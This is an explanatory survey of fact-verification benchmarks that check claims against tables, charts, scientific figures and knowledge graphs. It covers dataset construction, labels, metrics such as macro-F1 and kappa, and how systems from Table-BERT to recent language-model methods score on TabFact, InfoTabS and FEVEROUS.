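# Benchmarks for checking claims against tables, charts, figures and knowledge graphs

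## What does it mean to check a claim against evidence, and why go beyond text?

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to decide. Researchers in natural language processing also call it fact verification or fact-checking. They study it with benchmarks, which are collections of claims with known answers, and score systems by how many claims they judge correctly. Early benchmarks mostly took their evidence from written text. Since 2019, a growing number have used structured evidence, whose layout carries part of its meaning. This includes tables, databases, charts, scientific figures and knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object.

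Fact-checking has to go beyond text because much of what people assert in public is a summary of numbers. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) opens with two American examples. In August 2023, President Joe Biden said that US inflation was close to 3 percent, the lowest among the leading economies. In August 2025, President Donald Trump said that Washington, D.C. had 41 homicides per 100,000 people. For evidence, the paper points to about ten spreadsheets of consumer prices for the first claim and a police file listing individual crimes for the second. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023) argue in *SCITAB* that the data behind a scientific finding are usually in a table or figure, while earlier benchmarks looked mainly at abstracts. In *ChartCheck*, Akhtar, Subedi and colleagues (2023) cite a study of Twitter posts which found that people misled others more often by reasoning badly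 from a chart than by drawing a deceptive one.

### The task and its labels

In symbols, claim verification is a function that takes a claim c and evidence E and returns a label y:

y = f(c, E), where y is "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

E varies between benchmarks. In *TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), it is a single table, represented as a grid of cells with row and column numbers. In *DARE* (2026), which describes a system for knowledge graphs, it is the whole graph. A small invented table of a ferry company's boats can illustrate the labels.

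| Ferry | Built | Passengers | Home port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1998 | 220 | Norhaven |
| Birch | 2007 | 340 | Norhaven |
| Cedar | 2015 | 310 | Eastwick |

The table supports the claim "Two of the ferries carry more than 300 passengers" because the passenger column has two numbers above 300. Checking "The newest ferry carries the most passengers" requires two columns. The table refutes this claim because the newest ferry, the Cedar, has room for 310 passengers and the Birch has room for 340. "The Cedar burns less fuel than the Alder" may well be right, since newer engines tend to use less fuel, but the table has no fuel column. The correct label is "not enough information", and a system that answers "supported" because the claim sounds plausible is wrong.

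Now suppose the table is a year old and the company has since refitted the Cedar to hold 360 people. The claim about the newest ferry is now true, but the table still refutes it. "Refuted" is a verdict on the claim given this particular evidence, and it stands until somebody supplies a newer table. *Reading and Reasoning over Chart Images for Evidence-based Automated Fact-Checking* (Akhtar, Cocarascu and Simperl, 2023), which introduced the ChartFC dataset, uses the labels "supports" and "refutes" instead of "true" and "false" for this reason. The distinction also matters in practice because a language model can answer from facts it learned in training, and so give an answer that is true but contradicts the table.

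### FEVER, the text-only starting point

Most later work builds on FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which uses text alone. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) employed 50 annotators, people who write or label examples, and split the work into two stages. In the first, an annotator received a random sentence from the opening section of one of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and used it to write claims, each about a single fact. The annotator then altered those claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, replacing one thing with a similar or dissimilar one, or making them more general or more specific. Some altered claims were still true, while others were false or impossible to verify or refute from Wikipedia. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", and wording like this can reveal the label.

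In the second stage, annotators labelled each claim, knowing the page but not the original sentence. When they chose "supported" or "refuted", they also marked the sentences that justified the choice. About 17 percent of claims needed more than one sentence as evidence.

In FEVER, a system must find the relevant sentences in Wikipedia and then label the claim, and a "supported" or "refuted" label counts only if the system also returns the right sentences. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built labelled 50.91 percent of claims correctly, but only 31.87 percent when correct evidence was also required. *SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls the setting in which a system must find its own evidence open-domain, and contrasts it with context-grounded verification, in which the benchmark supplies the evidence with the claim. Most benchmarks for tables and charts supply the evidence,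 so they test reading and reasoning separately from search.

FEVER also showed how hard it is to separate "refuted" from "not enough information". Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators that this does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that verdict unnatural. For *FEVEROUS*, a successor that adds tables to the text, they told annotators to ask whether the claim would mislead them, and under that rule the same sentence does refute it. Because the correct label differs between the two datasets, a system trained on FEVER will lose marks on such claims in FEVEROUS even if it reads the evidence correctly.

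Later designers dealt with the border in different ways. Chen and colleagues dropped the third label from TabFact because annotators agreed poorly on it and easily confused it with "refuted". Theologitis and colleagues kept it for ClaimDB but confined it to claims that no reading of the database could settle. Some concern matters the database does not cover, such as homeschooling in a file of school enrolments. Others are opinions, such as which town has the most nurturing schools, or speculation about what would have happened if a school had opened. This makes the labels more reliable, though a claim about "nurturing" schools is probably easy to spot as undecidable without opening the database.

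### What a table, a chart or a graph demands

Tables connect facts by position rather than grammar, so the reader has to put the connection into words. *INFOTABS* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) uses Wikipedia infoboxes, the panels of facts at the side of an article. One example is the infobox for dressage, a horse-riding sport. Its "Mixed gender" row has the entry "Yes", which a reader can take to mean that both men and women compete. Another row mentions individuals and teams at international level. The claim that a dressage athlete can take part in both individual and team events is labelled neutral, presumably because the row leaves open whether the same person may do both.

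Finding the right cell can be hard. *SemEval-2021 Task 9* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the SEM-TAB-FACTS dataset, whose tables come from journal articles. Headers in these tables are often nested, and a reader has to trace a number back through several of them to know what it means. Checking a claim can then require arithmetic. One refuted claim in TabFact is that an election had five candidates, two Democrats and three Republicans. No cell contains any of those totals, so a system has to make three counts. Lu and colleagues took 100 claims about tables in computer science papers and broke the checking of each into elementary steps, 476 in all. Looking up a cell made up 20.6 percent of the steps and comparing two numbers 19.5 percent. The rest included subtracting, dividing, ranking and applying background knowledge, some of it from the table's caption and some from the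 field. ClaimDB's databases hold 4.6 million records on average, far more than a language model can take in, so a system has to write a program to do the counting.

A chart adds another step, because the numbers may not be printed on it. Akhtar and colleagues examined 100 of the charts in ChartCheck and found that just under half label their data points with values. On the others, the reader has to estimate values by following a bar or line to the axis. If there is a legend, the reader must also match a colour or pattern to a name to know which line to follow. Charts from climate science are harder still. *ClimateViz* (Su, Si and colleagues, 2025) includes some with two vertical axes and some with shaded bands for uncertainty. In a sample of 300 claims, 79 percent required three or four distinct kinds of reading, such as taking a value off the chart, comparing two dates and spotting an odd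 spike. The form of the evidence makes a difference even when the content is identical. *Format Matters* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on the same data as a table and as a chart. The models did worse with the chart, while people did well with both.

In a knowledge graph every fact is explicit, and the hard part is getting from one fact to the next. *FactKG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses DBpedia, a public graph of about 100 million triples. One example is a claim about a cruise ship, "AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg", which doesn't name the company. A system has to find the triple (AIDAstella, shipBuilder, Meyer Werft), then the triple that gives Meyer Werft's location as Papenburg. It must also match the word "built" to the relation shipBuilder. Gaps in the graph raise the Shakira problem again. If the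 location were missing, a system with three labels could answer "not enough information", but *DARE* and *FactKG* allow only "supported" and "refuted".

Checking news photographs is a different task, mostly a matter of determining whether someone has manipulated an image or taken it out of context. Akhtar and colleagues note that a fake can be detected from the image alone, without comparing it to a claim.

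### Accuracy, macro-F1, chance and agreement

Accuracy is the share of claims that a system labels correctly. It means little unless compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. This is 50 percent for two equally common labels, as in SciVer, and about 33 percent for three, as in FEVER's test set. Where one label is more common than the others, a system can beat random guessing by giving that label every time. ChartFC's test set has 1,591 claims, of which 885 are supported, so a system that always answers "supported" without looking at the chart scores 55.6 percent. The best model that Akhtar and colleagues built for it reached 63.8 percent, about 8 points above that baseline and almost 14 points above random guessing.

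Macro-F1 guards against this kind of inflated score. It uses the precision and recall for each label. For the label "refuted", precision is the share of the system's "refuted" answers that are right, and recall is the share of refuted claims that the system labels correctly. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

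*MuSciClaims* (Lal, Kashi and colleagues, 2025), for example, is a benchmark for checking claims against figures from physics, chemistry and biology papers. One of the models tested was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On supported claims it had a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.88, for an F1 of 2 × 0.41 × 0.88 / 1.29 = 0.56. On neutral claims, which come with an unrelated figure from the same paper, its F1 was 0.55. On contradicted claims its F1 was 0.17, because it caught only a tenth of them. Its macro-F1 was (0.56 + 0.55 + 0.17) / 3 = 0.43. Its accuracy was a little under one half, which is well above chance and does not show that the model missed most contradictions.

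The gap can be much wider. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports macro-F1 beside micro-F1, which pools all the answers before computing the score and equals accuracy when every claim gets exactly one label. On the paper's general science claims, the open model Pixtral-12B scored 59.2 on micro-F1 and 41.9 on macro-F1. Micro-F1 alone would make the model look mediocre, but the lower macro-F1 suggests that it largely neglects a label.

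Fleiss' kappa applies to the people who labelled the data. It measures how far they agree with one another beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p is the agreement observed and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than luck. Chen and colleagues gave 1,000 of TabFact's claims to five workers each and obtained 0.75. If chance agreement is about one half, as it is for two equally common labels, this corresponds to an observed agreement of 87.5 percent: two workers picked at random would disagree on one claim in eight. FEVER's kappa is 0.68, with three labels and the extra burden of finding the evidence. Some claims are evidently open to argument, and a difference of a point or two between systems near the top of the scale may reflect those claims more than any skill.

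### The main datasets

Fifteen datasets come up repeatedly in this field. One of the newest, *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), creates refuted examples by altering the table or figure and leaving the claim as its authors wrote it. This lets researchers measure pair accuracy, the share of claims that a system labels correctly both with the original evidence and with an altered copy that refutes them.

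| Year | Dataset | Evidence | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | FEVER | Wikipedia sentences | 185,445 |
| 2019 | TabFact | One Wikipedia table | 117,854 |
| 2020 | InfoTabS | One Wikipedia infobox | 23,738 |
| 2021 | SEM-TAB-FACTS | One table from a journal article | 5,715 |
| 2021 | FEVEROUS | Wikipedia sentences and table cells | 87,026 |
| 2023 | ChartFC | One bar chart drawn from a TabFact table | 15,886 |
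| 2023 | FactKG | Knowledge graph (DBpedia) | 108,674 |
| 2023 | SciTab | One table from a computer science paper | 1,225 |
| 2023 | ChartCheck | One chart from Wikimedia Commons | 10,480 |
| 2025 | SciVer | Text, tables and charts from a computer science paper | 3,000 |
| 2025 | MuSciClaims | One figure from a science paper | 1,515 |
| 2025 | ClimateViz | One climate chart | 49,862 |
| 2026 | ClaimDB | One database of several tables | 53,368 |
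| 2026 | SciClaimEval | One table or figure from a paper | 1,664 |
| 2026 | M2-Verify | One figure and its caption from a paper | 469,264 |

Other publications sometimes give different sizes for the same dataset. Chen and colleagues collected 118,275 claims for TabFact and removed about 400 that belonged to faulty tables. The figure for SEM-TAB-FACTS includes the claims that people wrote or checked, but not the other 179,345 that a program generated from templates. *Format Matters* lists 918 claims for MuSciClaims, which counts only the biology portion of that dataset.

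Size is also a poor guide to how much human care went into a dataset. Eighteen graduate students, each with at least two published papers, wrote the 3,000 claims in SciVer, and a second expert reviewed each claim. M2-Verify is more than 150 times as large, but language models extracted or altered its claims, and experts checked only a sample.

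## How do benchmarks test reasoning over a single table?

A single small table is the simplest kind of structured evidence, because the system doesn't have to search for it. TabFact has been the main benchmark for this kind of evidence since 2019, and researchers were still publishing scores on it in the summer of 2026. Its tables average 14 rows and five or six columns, so most of the difficulty comes after finding the right cells.

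### Building TabFact

Chen and colleagues took 16,573 Wikipedia tables from the WikiTables collection, leaving out very large or complicated ones, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write claims about them through two channels. In the simple channel, workers earned 45 cents for five claims, each about one row and close to the wording of its cells. In the complex channel, they earned 75 cents for five claims that combined several rows, for instance by counting, averaging or finding the highest value, and that reworded the table's contents. The instructions gave examples based on a table of television show contestants. "Jenn Grijalva is Runner-Up of the challenge" was too easy for the complex channel because one row was enough to check it, while "there are three male winners in the challenge" was acceptable. Chen and colleagues collected 50,244 simple claims and 68,031 complex ones.

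Workers made the refuted claims by rewriting supported ones. Reviewers then read one claim from each batch of five and could reject the whole batch. Claims could not contain vague words such as "might" or "few", and the table alone had to support or contradict each one. Finally, other workers, paid 5 cents per claim, decided which claims to keep. They rejected about 18 percent of the supported claims and 27 percent of the refuted ones, which suggests that it is difficult to turn a true sentence into a plainly false one.

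Dropping the neutral label had already removed many borderline claims, and the filtering removed many more. Chen and colleagues measured agreement, the kappa of 0.75, on the clearer claims that remained. Agreement would probably be lower on claims that people make in public.

TabFact's test set has 12,779 claims, about two thirds of them complex. Chen and colleagues also set aside a small test set of about 2,000 claims to measure human performance. Five workers judged each claim, and their majority verdict matched the label 92.1 percent of the time. Every later comparison with human performance on TabFact uses this figure.

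### Checking a compound claim

The election claim from TabFact mentioned earlier shows what a complex claim demands. Most of its table looks like this:

| District | Incumbent | Party | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California 3 | John E. Moss | democratic | re-elected |
| California 5 | Phillip Burton | democratic | re-elected |
| California 8 | George Paul Miller | democratic | lost renomination, democratic hold |
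| California 14 | Jerome R. Waldie | republican | re-elected |
| California 15 | John J. McFall | republican | re-elected |

The claim is that there are five candidates in total, two Democrats and three Republicans. It is true only if all three numbers are correct. Two operations are enough to check them: *filter*, which keeps only the rows that meet a condition, and *count*, which returns the number of rows left.

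1. Count all the rows. The result is 5, and the claim gives 5, so this part is true.
2. Filter for rows whose party is "democratic", then count. The result is 3, and the claim gives 2, so this part is false.
3. Filter for rows whose party is "republican", then count. The result is 2, and the claim gives 3, so this part is false.
4. Join the three results with "and". One false part is enough to make the whole false, so the label is "refuted".

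Real tables are messier than this procedure allows for. The full table has a fifth column that names everyone who stood in each district. It lists nine candidates, so the first part of the claim is also false if "candidates" is taken literally. The same column lists Waldie and McFall as Democrats, although the party column lists them as Republicans. The claim is false either way, but the conflict between the columns affects another claim about the same table, that three of the incumbents are Democrats. That claim is labelled as supported, but it is true only if the party column is right.

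Other claims depend more on understanding language than on arithmetic. One example is the claim that Moss and Miller both won re-election. To refute it, a system has to understand that "lost renomination, democratic hold" means Miller's party kept the seat with a different candidate.

### Table-BERT: the table as text

Chen and colleagues built two systems, one suited to each kind of difficulty. Table-BERT treats the table as text and uses BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text. It first keeps only the columns that share a name or value with the claim, because BERT can take in only a limited amount of text. It then linearises the remaining columns, which means writing them out as one string. Finally, it feeds the string and the claim to BERT, which has been trained further on TabFact and returns a probability that the table supports the claim. A probability above one half counts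 as "supported".

The way the table was written out made a large difference. A version that listed the cells with a separator between them scored 50.4 percent, no better than guessing. Another version put the cells into rough sentences, such as "row one's game is 51; the date is February", and scored 65.1 percent. Chen and colleagues attributed the gain to the connecting words. BERT had been trained on prose, and words such as "is" and "row one's" linked each value to its heading in a form it had already learned. Reading down the columns instead of along the rows cut the score to about 57 percent, probably because it scattered each row's facts across the string.

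The comparison did not fully isolate the effect of wording. The version without sentences also restarted BERT's count of word positions at every cell and supplied the column names through a separate input, and BERT had not been trained with either arrangement before. Later results suggest that sentences are not essential. On InfoTabS, Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, on tables written either as sentences or as heading-value pairs. It scored 74.9 percent with the sentences and 75.1 percent with the pairs.

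### The Latent Program Algorithm and spurious programs

The second system, the Latent Program Algorithm, tries to find the steps of a calculation like the one above and run them. "Latent" means that nobody tells it the right program. It works as follows:

1. It matches words and numbers in the claim to cells in the table.
2. It looks for trigger words, which narrow down a list of about 50 functions. "More", for example, brings in the function that tests whether one number is greater than another.
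3. It tries combinations of these functions, feeding the result of one into the next. A program is complete when it returns true or false and has used every item matched in the first step. The search stops when it has more than 50 programs or when a program grows longer than seven steps.
4. A small neural network, the ranker, scores how well each program fits the claim. The output of the best-ranked program becomes the label.

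| System | Full test | Simple claims | Complex claims | Small test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-BERT, cells only | 50.4 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 50.3 |
| Table-BERT, sentences | 65.1 | 79.1 | 58.2 | 68.1 |
| Latent Program Algorithm, equal votes | 58.2 | 68.5 | 53.2 | 61.5 |
| Latent Program Algorithm, ranker | 65.0 | 78.4 | 58.5 | 68.6 |
| People | – | – | – | 92.1 |

The best versions of the Latent Program Algorithm and Table-BERT both get about 79 percent of the simple claims right and about 58 percent of the complex ones, where guessing would get 50. But they fail on different claims. In a sample of 200, the Latent Program Algorithm did better on counting and on finding the highest or lowest value. On claims that depended on the meaning of a phrase, it was barely better than guessing, while Table-BERT did much better. One claim required reading the tennis score "7-5, 6-4" as two wins, which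 none of the algorithm's 50 functions could do. Table-BERT was inconsistent, sometimes getting an easy claim wrong and a hard one right.

An apparent advantage of a program is that anyone can read it and see why the system reached its verdict. Chen and colleagues checked 100 claims by hand to see whether those reasons were sound. The system had matched the words to the right cells in 58 percent of the claims, and in 51 percent of those the search had found a correct program. A correct program was therefore available for just under 30 percent of claims, although accuracy was 65 percent.

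The difference comes from spurious programs, which return the right label for the wrong reason. In the election example, a program that tests whether more than three incumbents are Republicans returns "false", and so does the correct program. With only two possible answers, a wrong program will often be right by luck. Suppose the system used a correct program whenever it had one and tossed a coin otherwise. Its expected accuracy would be

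0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65,

which is the score it achieved. The match is partly a coincidence, because the ranker often passed over a correct program that the search had found. The wrong programs must therefore have done somewhat better than a coin. That is not surprising given how the ranker learned. Since TabFact supplies labels but not programs, Chen and colleagues trained it to prefer any program that had returned the right label, and this rewards spurious programs as much as correct ones. They also published about 1,400 claims with programs written by people, which gives later systems something better to learn from.

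### InfoTabS and its three test sets

InfoTabS uses infoboxes, which mix dates, places, names and phrases, so the reader has to know how the entries relate. In a TabFact table, every entry in a column is of the same type, so a system can count or compare them. Each InfoTabS worker saw one infobox and wrote three sentences about it: one true, one false and one that might be either. The instructions discouraged workers from copying the table, adding "not" or just changing a number. In a sample from the development set, about 49 percent of the sentences required common sense or general knowledge, for example to decide whether somebody born in New York in May was born in summer.

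The most influential part of the design is its three test sets, each with 1,800 claims about 200 infoboxes. Gupta and colleagues thought that a single test set drawn from the same source as the training data could not distinguish reasoning from learned habits, so they changed one thing at a time across the test sets.

| Test set | Difference from the training data | People | RoBERTa-large (2020) |
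|---|---|---|---|
| α1 | None: similar tables and claims | 84.0 | 75.1 |
| α2 | Experts reworded claims to swap "true" and "false" | 83.9 | 69.0 |
| α3 | Infoboxes on new topics, such as diseases and festivals | 79.3 | 64.6 |

For α2, experts changed about two words per sentence. For example, a table that supports "Album X was released in the 21st century" refutes "Album X was released before the 21st century". Other researchers later altered the tables instead of the claims. People did as well on α2 as on α1, while the model lost six points, so some of its success on α1 must have come from wording that correlated with a label. The evidence from α3 is weaker. The model fell by more than ten points, but people also fell by almost five, which suggests that some of the new infoboxes were harder.

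### Teaching models table operations, 2020 to 2022

The next systems for TabFact tried to combine the strengths of the first two. LogicFactChecker and ProgVGAT, both from 2020, generated programs and passed them to a neural network along with the text, which raised accuracy on the full test set to 71.7 and 74.4 percent. They were soon overtaken by table pre-training, a simpler approach that trains the model on large numbers of tables before it sees TabFact. *PASTA* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) collected the scores.

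| System | Year | Practice on tables | Full test | Complex claims | Small test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-BERT | 2019 | None | 65.1 | 58.2 | 68.1 |
| Tapas | 2020 | Artificial claims about tables | 81.0 | 75.6 | 83.9 |
| Tapex | 2021 | Predicting the results of database queries | 84.2 | 79.6 | 85.9 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 2021 | None | 86.2 | 82.9 | 86.5 |
| PASTA | 2022 | Filling gaps in sentences about tables | 89.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 |

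Tapas extends BERT with codes that mark each word's row and column. It was trained further on artificial claims, some generated from a grammar. Tapex was trained to imitate a database. Given a table and a query in SQL, the standard database query language, it had to produce the answer without running the query.

PASTA starts from DeBERTaV3, a general language model, and trains it on 1.2 million fill-in-the-gap exercises. In "The Palazzo has more floors than Las Vegas Hilton", the missing word is "more", and the model can supply it only by looking up both buildings in the table and comparing them. Ordinary language-model training hides words at random, and most hidden words, such as "has" or "the", are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence. Gu and colleagues generated their exercises from sentence templates, each paired with a SQL query that ran on the table to find the correct answer.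 The exercises covered six operations, including summing, comparing and ranking. With equal amounts of training, the same model scored 87.9 percent on TabFact after the targeted exercises and 84.9 percent after random hiding.

The exercises used tables from WikiTables, which is also TabFact's source, so familiarity with the tables might explain part of the gain. Familiarity is probably not the main reason, because PASTA also beat DeBERTaV3 by five points on SEM-TAB-FACTS, whose tables come from journal articles. PASTA was weakest on claims that count distinct items, such as the number of nations in a tournament, where it scored 79.1 percent. Claims with more than two operations made up 16.5 percent of its errors but 11.3 percent of the test set.

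DeBERTaV3 was not specially trained on tables. It received each table as a string, with a marker for each row and a vertical bar between cells, a format similar to the one Table-BERT had used when it scored at chance. DeBERTaV3 still scored 86.2 percent, more than Tapas or Tapex, so a better general model had improved accuracy more than several years of designs made specifically for tables.

### Language models that write code or cut the table down

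Since about 2023, most systems have used large language models that can attempt the task from instructions and a few examples, without training on TabFact. Researchers have mainly added steps around the model. Binder has the model translate the claim into a SQL or Python program and runs that program. This returns to the approach of the Latent Program Algorithm, but uses a language model instead of a search. Dater has the model cut the table down to the relevant part and split the claim into smaller ones. Chain-of-Table has the model build a series of intermediate tables, for example by filtering the rows and then sorting them.

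How much such methods help depends heavily on the model. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of using the same models on TabFact's complex claims. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 64.1 percent when it had to answer immediately and 84.5 percent when it could first reason step by step in words. Letting it query the table with SQL raised this only to 86.4 percent, and Python to 85.9 percent, so most of the improvement came from letting it work through the problem, with or without code. The smaller Gemma3-12B got worse with tools, falling from 75.5 percent with reasoning in words to about 65 percent with either SQL or Python.

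Reasoning corrected Qwen3-32B's bias towards accepting claims. When the model answered at once, it recognised 90 percent of the supported claims but only 38 percent of the refuted ones. With reasoning, it got about 84 percent of each right. Du and colleagues also allowed the answer "not enough information", which is never correct in TabFact. Even with reasoning, the model gave this answer for about 5 percent of claims, which accounts for nearly a third of its remaining errors.

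Other researchers have had models check their own work. *Table-Critic* (Yu, Chen and Wang, 2025) divides this work among four copies of a language model, each with different instructions. One looks for mistakes in a chain of reasoning, another explains the first mistake, a third rewrites the chain from that point, and the fourth stores the lesson for later claims. With Qwen2.5-72B, this raised accuracy on the small test set from 85.1 to 92.6 percent, slightly above the human accuracy of 92.1 percent. *MAPLE* (Bai, Wang and Vu, 2025) uses a similar loop of solving, checking and reflecting, and reached 90.7 percent with Llama 3.3-70B.

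Small differences in scores between such papers mean little. Yu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-72B at 85.1 percent and Bai and colleagues measured it at 63.5 percent, both with a plain prompt on the same 2,024 claims. Differences in the prompt, or in how each team extracted an answer from the model's output, must account for most of that gap. An improvement over a weak baseline can therefore look much larger than it is.

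Large language models did not immediately make the older approach obsolete. *ProgramTab* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o-mini writes programs to process the table, and reports accuracy on TabFact comparable to that of PASTA, a much smaller model from 2022. The system needed no training on TabFact, which makes it easier to use on other tables.

### Scores above the human figure

*CRAFT* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on four models and reports the highest scores on TabFact so far. Its own method writes a second claim that conflicts with the first, has the model reason about both, and compares the evidence for each.

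| Method | Llama 3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-R1-14B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 83.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 94.7 |
| Binder | 79.9 | 84.0 | 89.5 | 94.5 |
| Dater | 89.9 | 89.7 | 92.1 | 95.9 |
| Chain-of-Table | 89.9 | 89.7 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Table-Critic | 92.1 | 92.9 | 93.3 | 95.5 |
| CRAFT | 94.1 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 96.2 |

Systems now score clearly above the human figure. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, beats it by more than two points with only a plain prompt. A version of CRAFT that includes steps from Chain-of-Table raises GPT-5-mini's score to 96.7 percent. The table also shows that the method used with the model now matters much less. CRAFT adds more than ten points to Llama 3.3-70B's score but only one and a half to GPT-5-mini's. Binder, which relies most on code, lowers every model's score.

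The 92.1 percent figure is a modest standard, however. It measures how often the majority of five crowd workers, doing a quick task, agreed with a label that other crowd workers had produced. Careful experts might well do better. A system can also score higher by matching mistaken labels if it has learned the habits of the people who wrote them, or has seen the dataset, which has been public since 2019.

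The small test set is also easier than the full one, because about half of its claims are simple, compared with about a third in the full set. *PoTable* (2024) counts 1,005 simple claims and 1,019 complex ones in the small set. PoTable's own system, which plans its steps and then writes code, scored 89 percent on this set with one model and 87 percent with another, but one of its scores on complex claims alone was 82.7 percent. Many papers on large language models report results on the small set, including *ALTER* (2024), which puts its size at 1,998 claims. Pan and colleagues very likely used it too, because their scores for older methods are very close to those of Yu and colleagues. Nobody has published a human score for complex claims alone. Du and colleagues' best result with GPT-4o was 91.2 percent, on a sample of 400 claims.

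The 2,024 claims cover only 298 tables, or about seven claims per table, so they are not all separate tests. *Evolving from Lessons* (2026) criticises TabFact for testing the same reasoning repeatedly, because its supported and refuted claims are mostly variations on one core claim. The paper turns the claims into questions instead, so a system must produce the answer itself and can no longer be right half the time by guessing.

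Systems have probably overtaken people on InfoTabS as well. *From Table to Cell* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model plans which columns to consult, another carries out the plan, and a third component checks that the second is attending to the right cells. The system scored 90.5 percent, while Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that carried out the plan, scored 75.9 percent on its own. The test used only 200 questions, so the margin of error is about four points either way, but even the bottom of that range is above the 84 percent that people scored on the easiest of the three test sets. The same system scored 90.1 percent on TabFact, where a margin that wide makes it unclear whether it did better than people.

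## What changes when the evidence must be found, or fills a whole database?

Every TabFact claim comes with the one table needed to check it. A journalist who wants to check a politician's figure for the murder rate must first work out which agency counts murders, find the file for the right year, and notice if a similar file counts something slightly different, such as all violent deaths. A benchmark that supplies the table removes this work from the task. It also guarantees that the table contains the answer, a guarantee the journalist doesn't have.

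### Taking the table away from TabFact

Schlichtkrull, Karpukhin and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Verification and Reranking for Open Fact Checking Over Tables*, measured how much it helps a system to be given the right table. They kept TabFact's claims but made their system search for the table among all 16,573 in the dataset. This is possible for most of the claims because they name the people, teams or places they are about, but a claim like "there are three male winners in the challenge" could fit many tables.

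The system works as follows:

1. It picks out the names in the claim and compares each one with every cell of every table, using the short sequences of letters they share. Rare sequences count for more. A table's score is the sum, over all the names, of the best match found anywhere in that table.
2. It keeps the five tables with the highest scores, cuts each down to its three best-matching columns and writes them out as rough sentences, as Table-BERT did.
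3. RoBERTa reads the claim with each table separately, and an extra layer then compares the five tables with one another.
4. The model gives a probability to every pairing of a table with a verdict, for example "the second table is the right one and the claim is true". Adding up the probabilities for "true" and for "false" across the five tables gives the label.

| Tables the system received | Accuracy |
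|---|---|
| The right table | 77.6 |
| Five best matches | 75.1 |
| Best match only | 73.2 |
| Five best matches, right table removed | 59.4 |
| Best match only, right table removed | 56.2 |
| Random tables | 53.1 |

Having to search cost only 2.5 points with five tables and 4.4 points with one. That is surprisingly little, because the best match was the wrong table for about 30 percent of claims. The system labelled 80.6 percent of claims correctly when the best match was the right table and roughly 55 percent when it was not. Together these figures almost reproduce the overall score:

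0.70 × 80.6 + 0.30 × 55 ≈ 73.

When the search failed to find the right table, accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than with that table. Lucky guesses still kept it above 50%, so the average accuracy shows little of the loss.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also found that some of the success with five tables came from the model sometimes relying on patterns across tables instead of checking the claim. If a team lost in three tables, the model predicted that it had probably lost in a fourth that the model had not seen. Such predictions raise accuracy, but they would be a poor reason to tell anyone that a claim is true.

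The search was also easier than a real one, because people wrote these claims while looking at the table and tended to repeat the names in it. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues widened the search to about 3 million Wikipedia tables, accuracy fell to 58.1 percent, six points above that of a model given no table.

### FEVEROUS: sentences and cells from all of Wikipedia

Like FEVER, FEVEROUS requires systems to give the evidence as well as the label, so a lucky guess is much less likely to score. The evidence can come from anywhere in the benchmark's version of English Wikipedia, which has 95.6 million sentences and 11.8 million tables, including infoboxes and lists. The 87,026 claims average 25 words, compared with nine in FEVER.

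Aly and colleagues employed 57 people to write the claims and 54 to check them, and nobody checked their own. Each writer saw either a table or four consecutive sentences from a page and wrote three claims. The first used only that material. The second also needed information from elsewhere on the page or from other pages, and the third altered one of the other two, for example by negating it or swapping a name. Writers preferred to write true claims, so Aly and colleagues told them whether the first claim should be true or false.

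The checkers then searched Wikipedia, chose a label and marked the sentences and cells that justified it. They needed evidence for every part of a claim to support it, but a claim is refuted if any part is contradicted. For example, two cells of an election table refute the claim that the Italian politician Roberto Fico received 57,119 votes in Naples in 2018, because they put the number at 61,819. For a claim that a country won the most gold medals, the checker has to mark the whole column of gold medal counts. About 40 percent of the evidence sets contain only sentences, a third contain only cells, and the rest combine the two.

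Two checkers marked exactly the same evidence for only 42 percent of claims. Their agreement on the label, measured by kappa, was 0.65 overall but 0.92 for claims where they had marked the same evidence.

### How a correct label can score zero

The main measure is the FEVEROUS score, which is the share of claims that a system gets right in both respects. For a single claim,

score = 1 if ŷ = y and E ⊆ Ê for at least one annotated evidence set E, and 0 otherwise.

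Here y is the correct label, ŷ is the system's label and Ê is the evidence it returned. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in E must also be in Ê. A system may return up to five sentences and 25 cells, with no penalty for irrelevant ones.

One supported claim is that Martin Berkeley wrote the screenplay for the western *Red Sundown*, that the story came from Lewis B. Patten, and that Patten often used the pen names Joseph Wayne, Lee Leighton and Lewis Ford. The annotated evidence is two cells from the film's infobox, which name Berkeley and Patten, and a sentence from Patten's page about the pen names. A system that returns only the two cells and answers "supported" has the correct label but scores 0, because nothing in the cells shows that Patten used those names. It would score 1 if it also returned the sentence, even with four irrelevant sentences alongside it.

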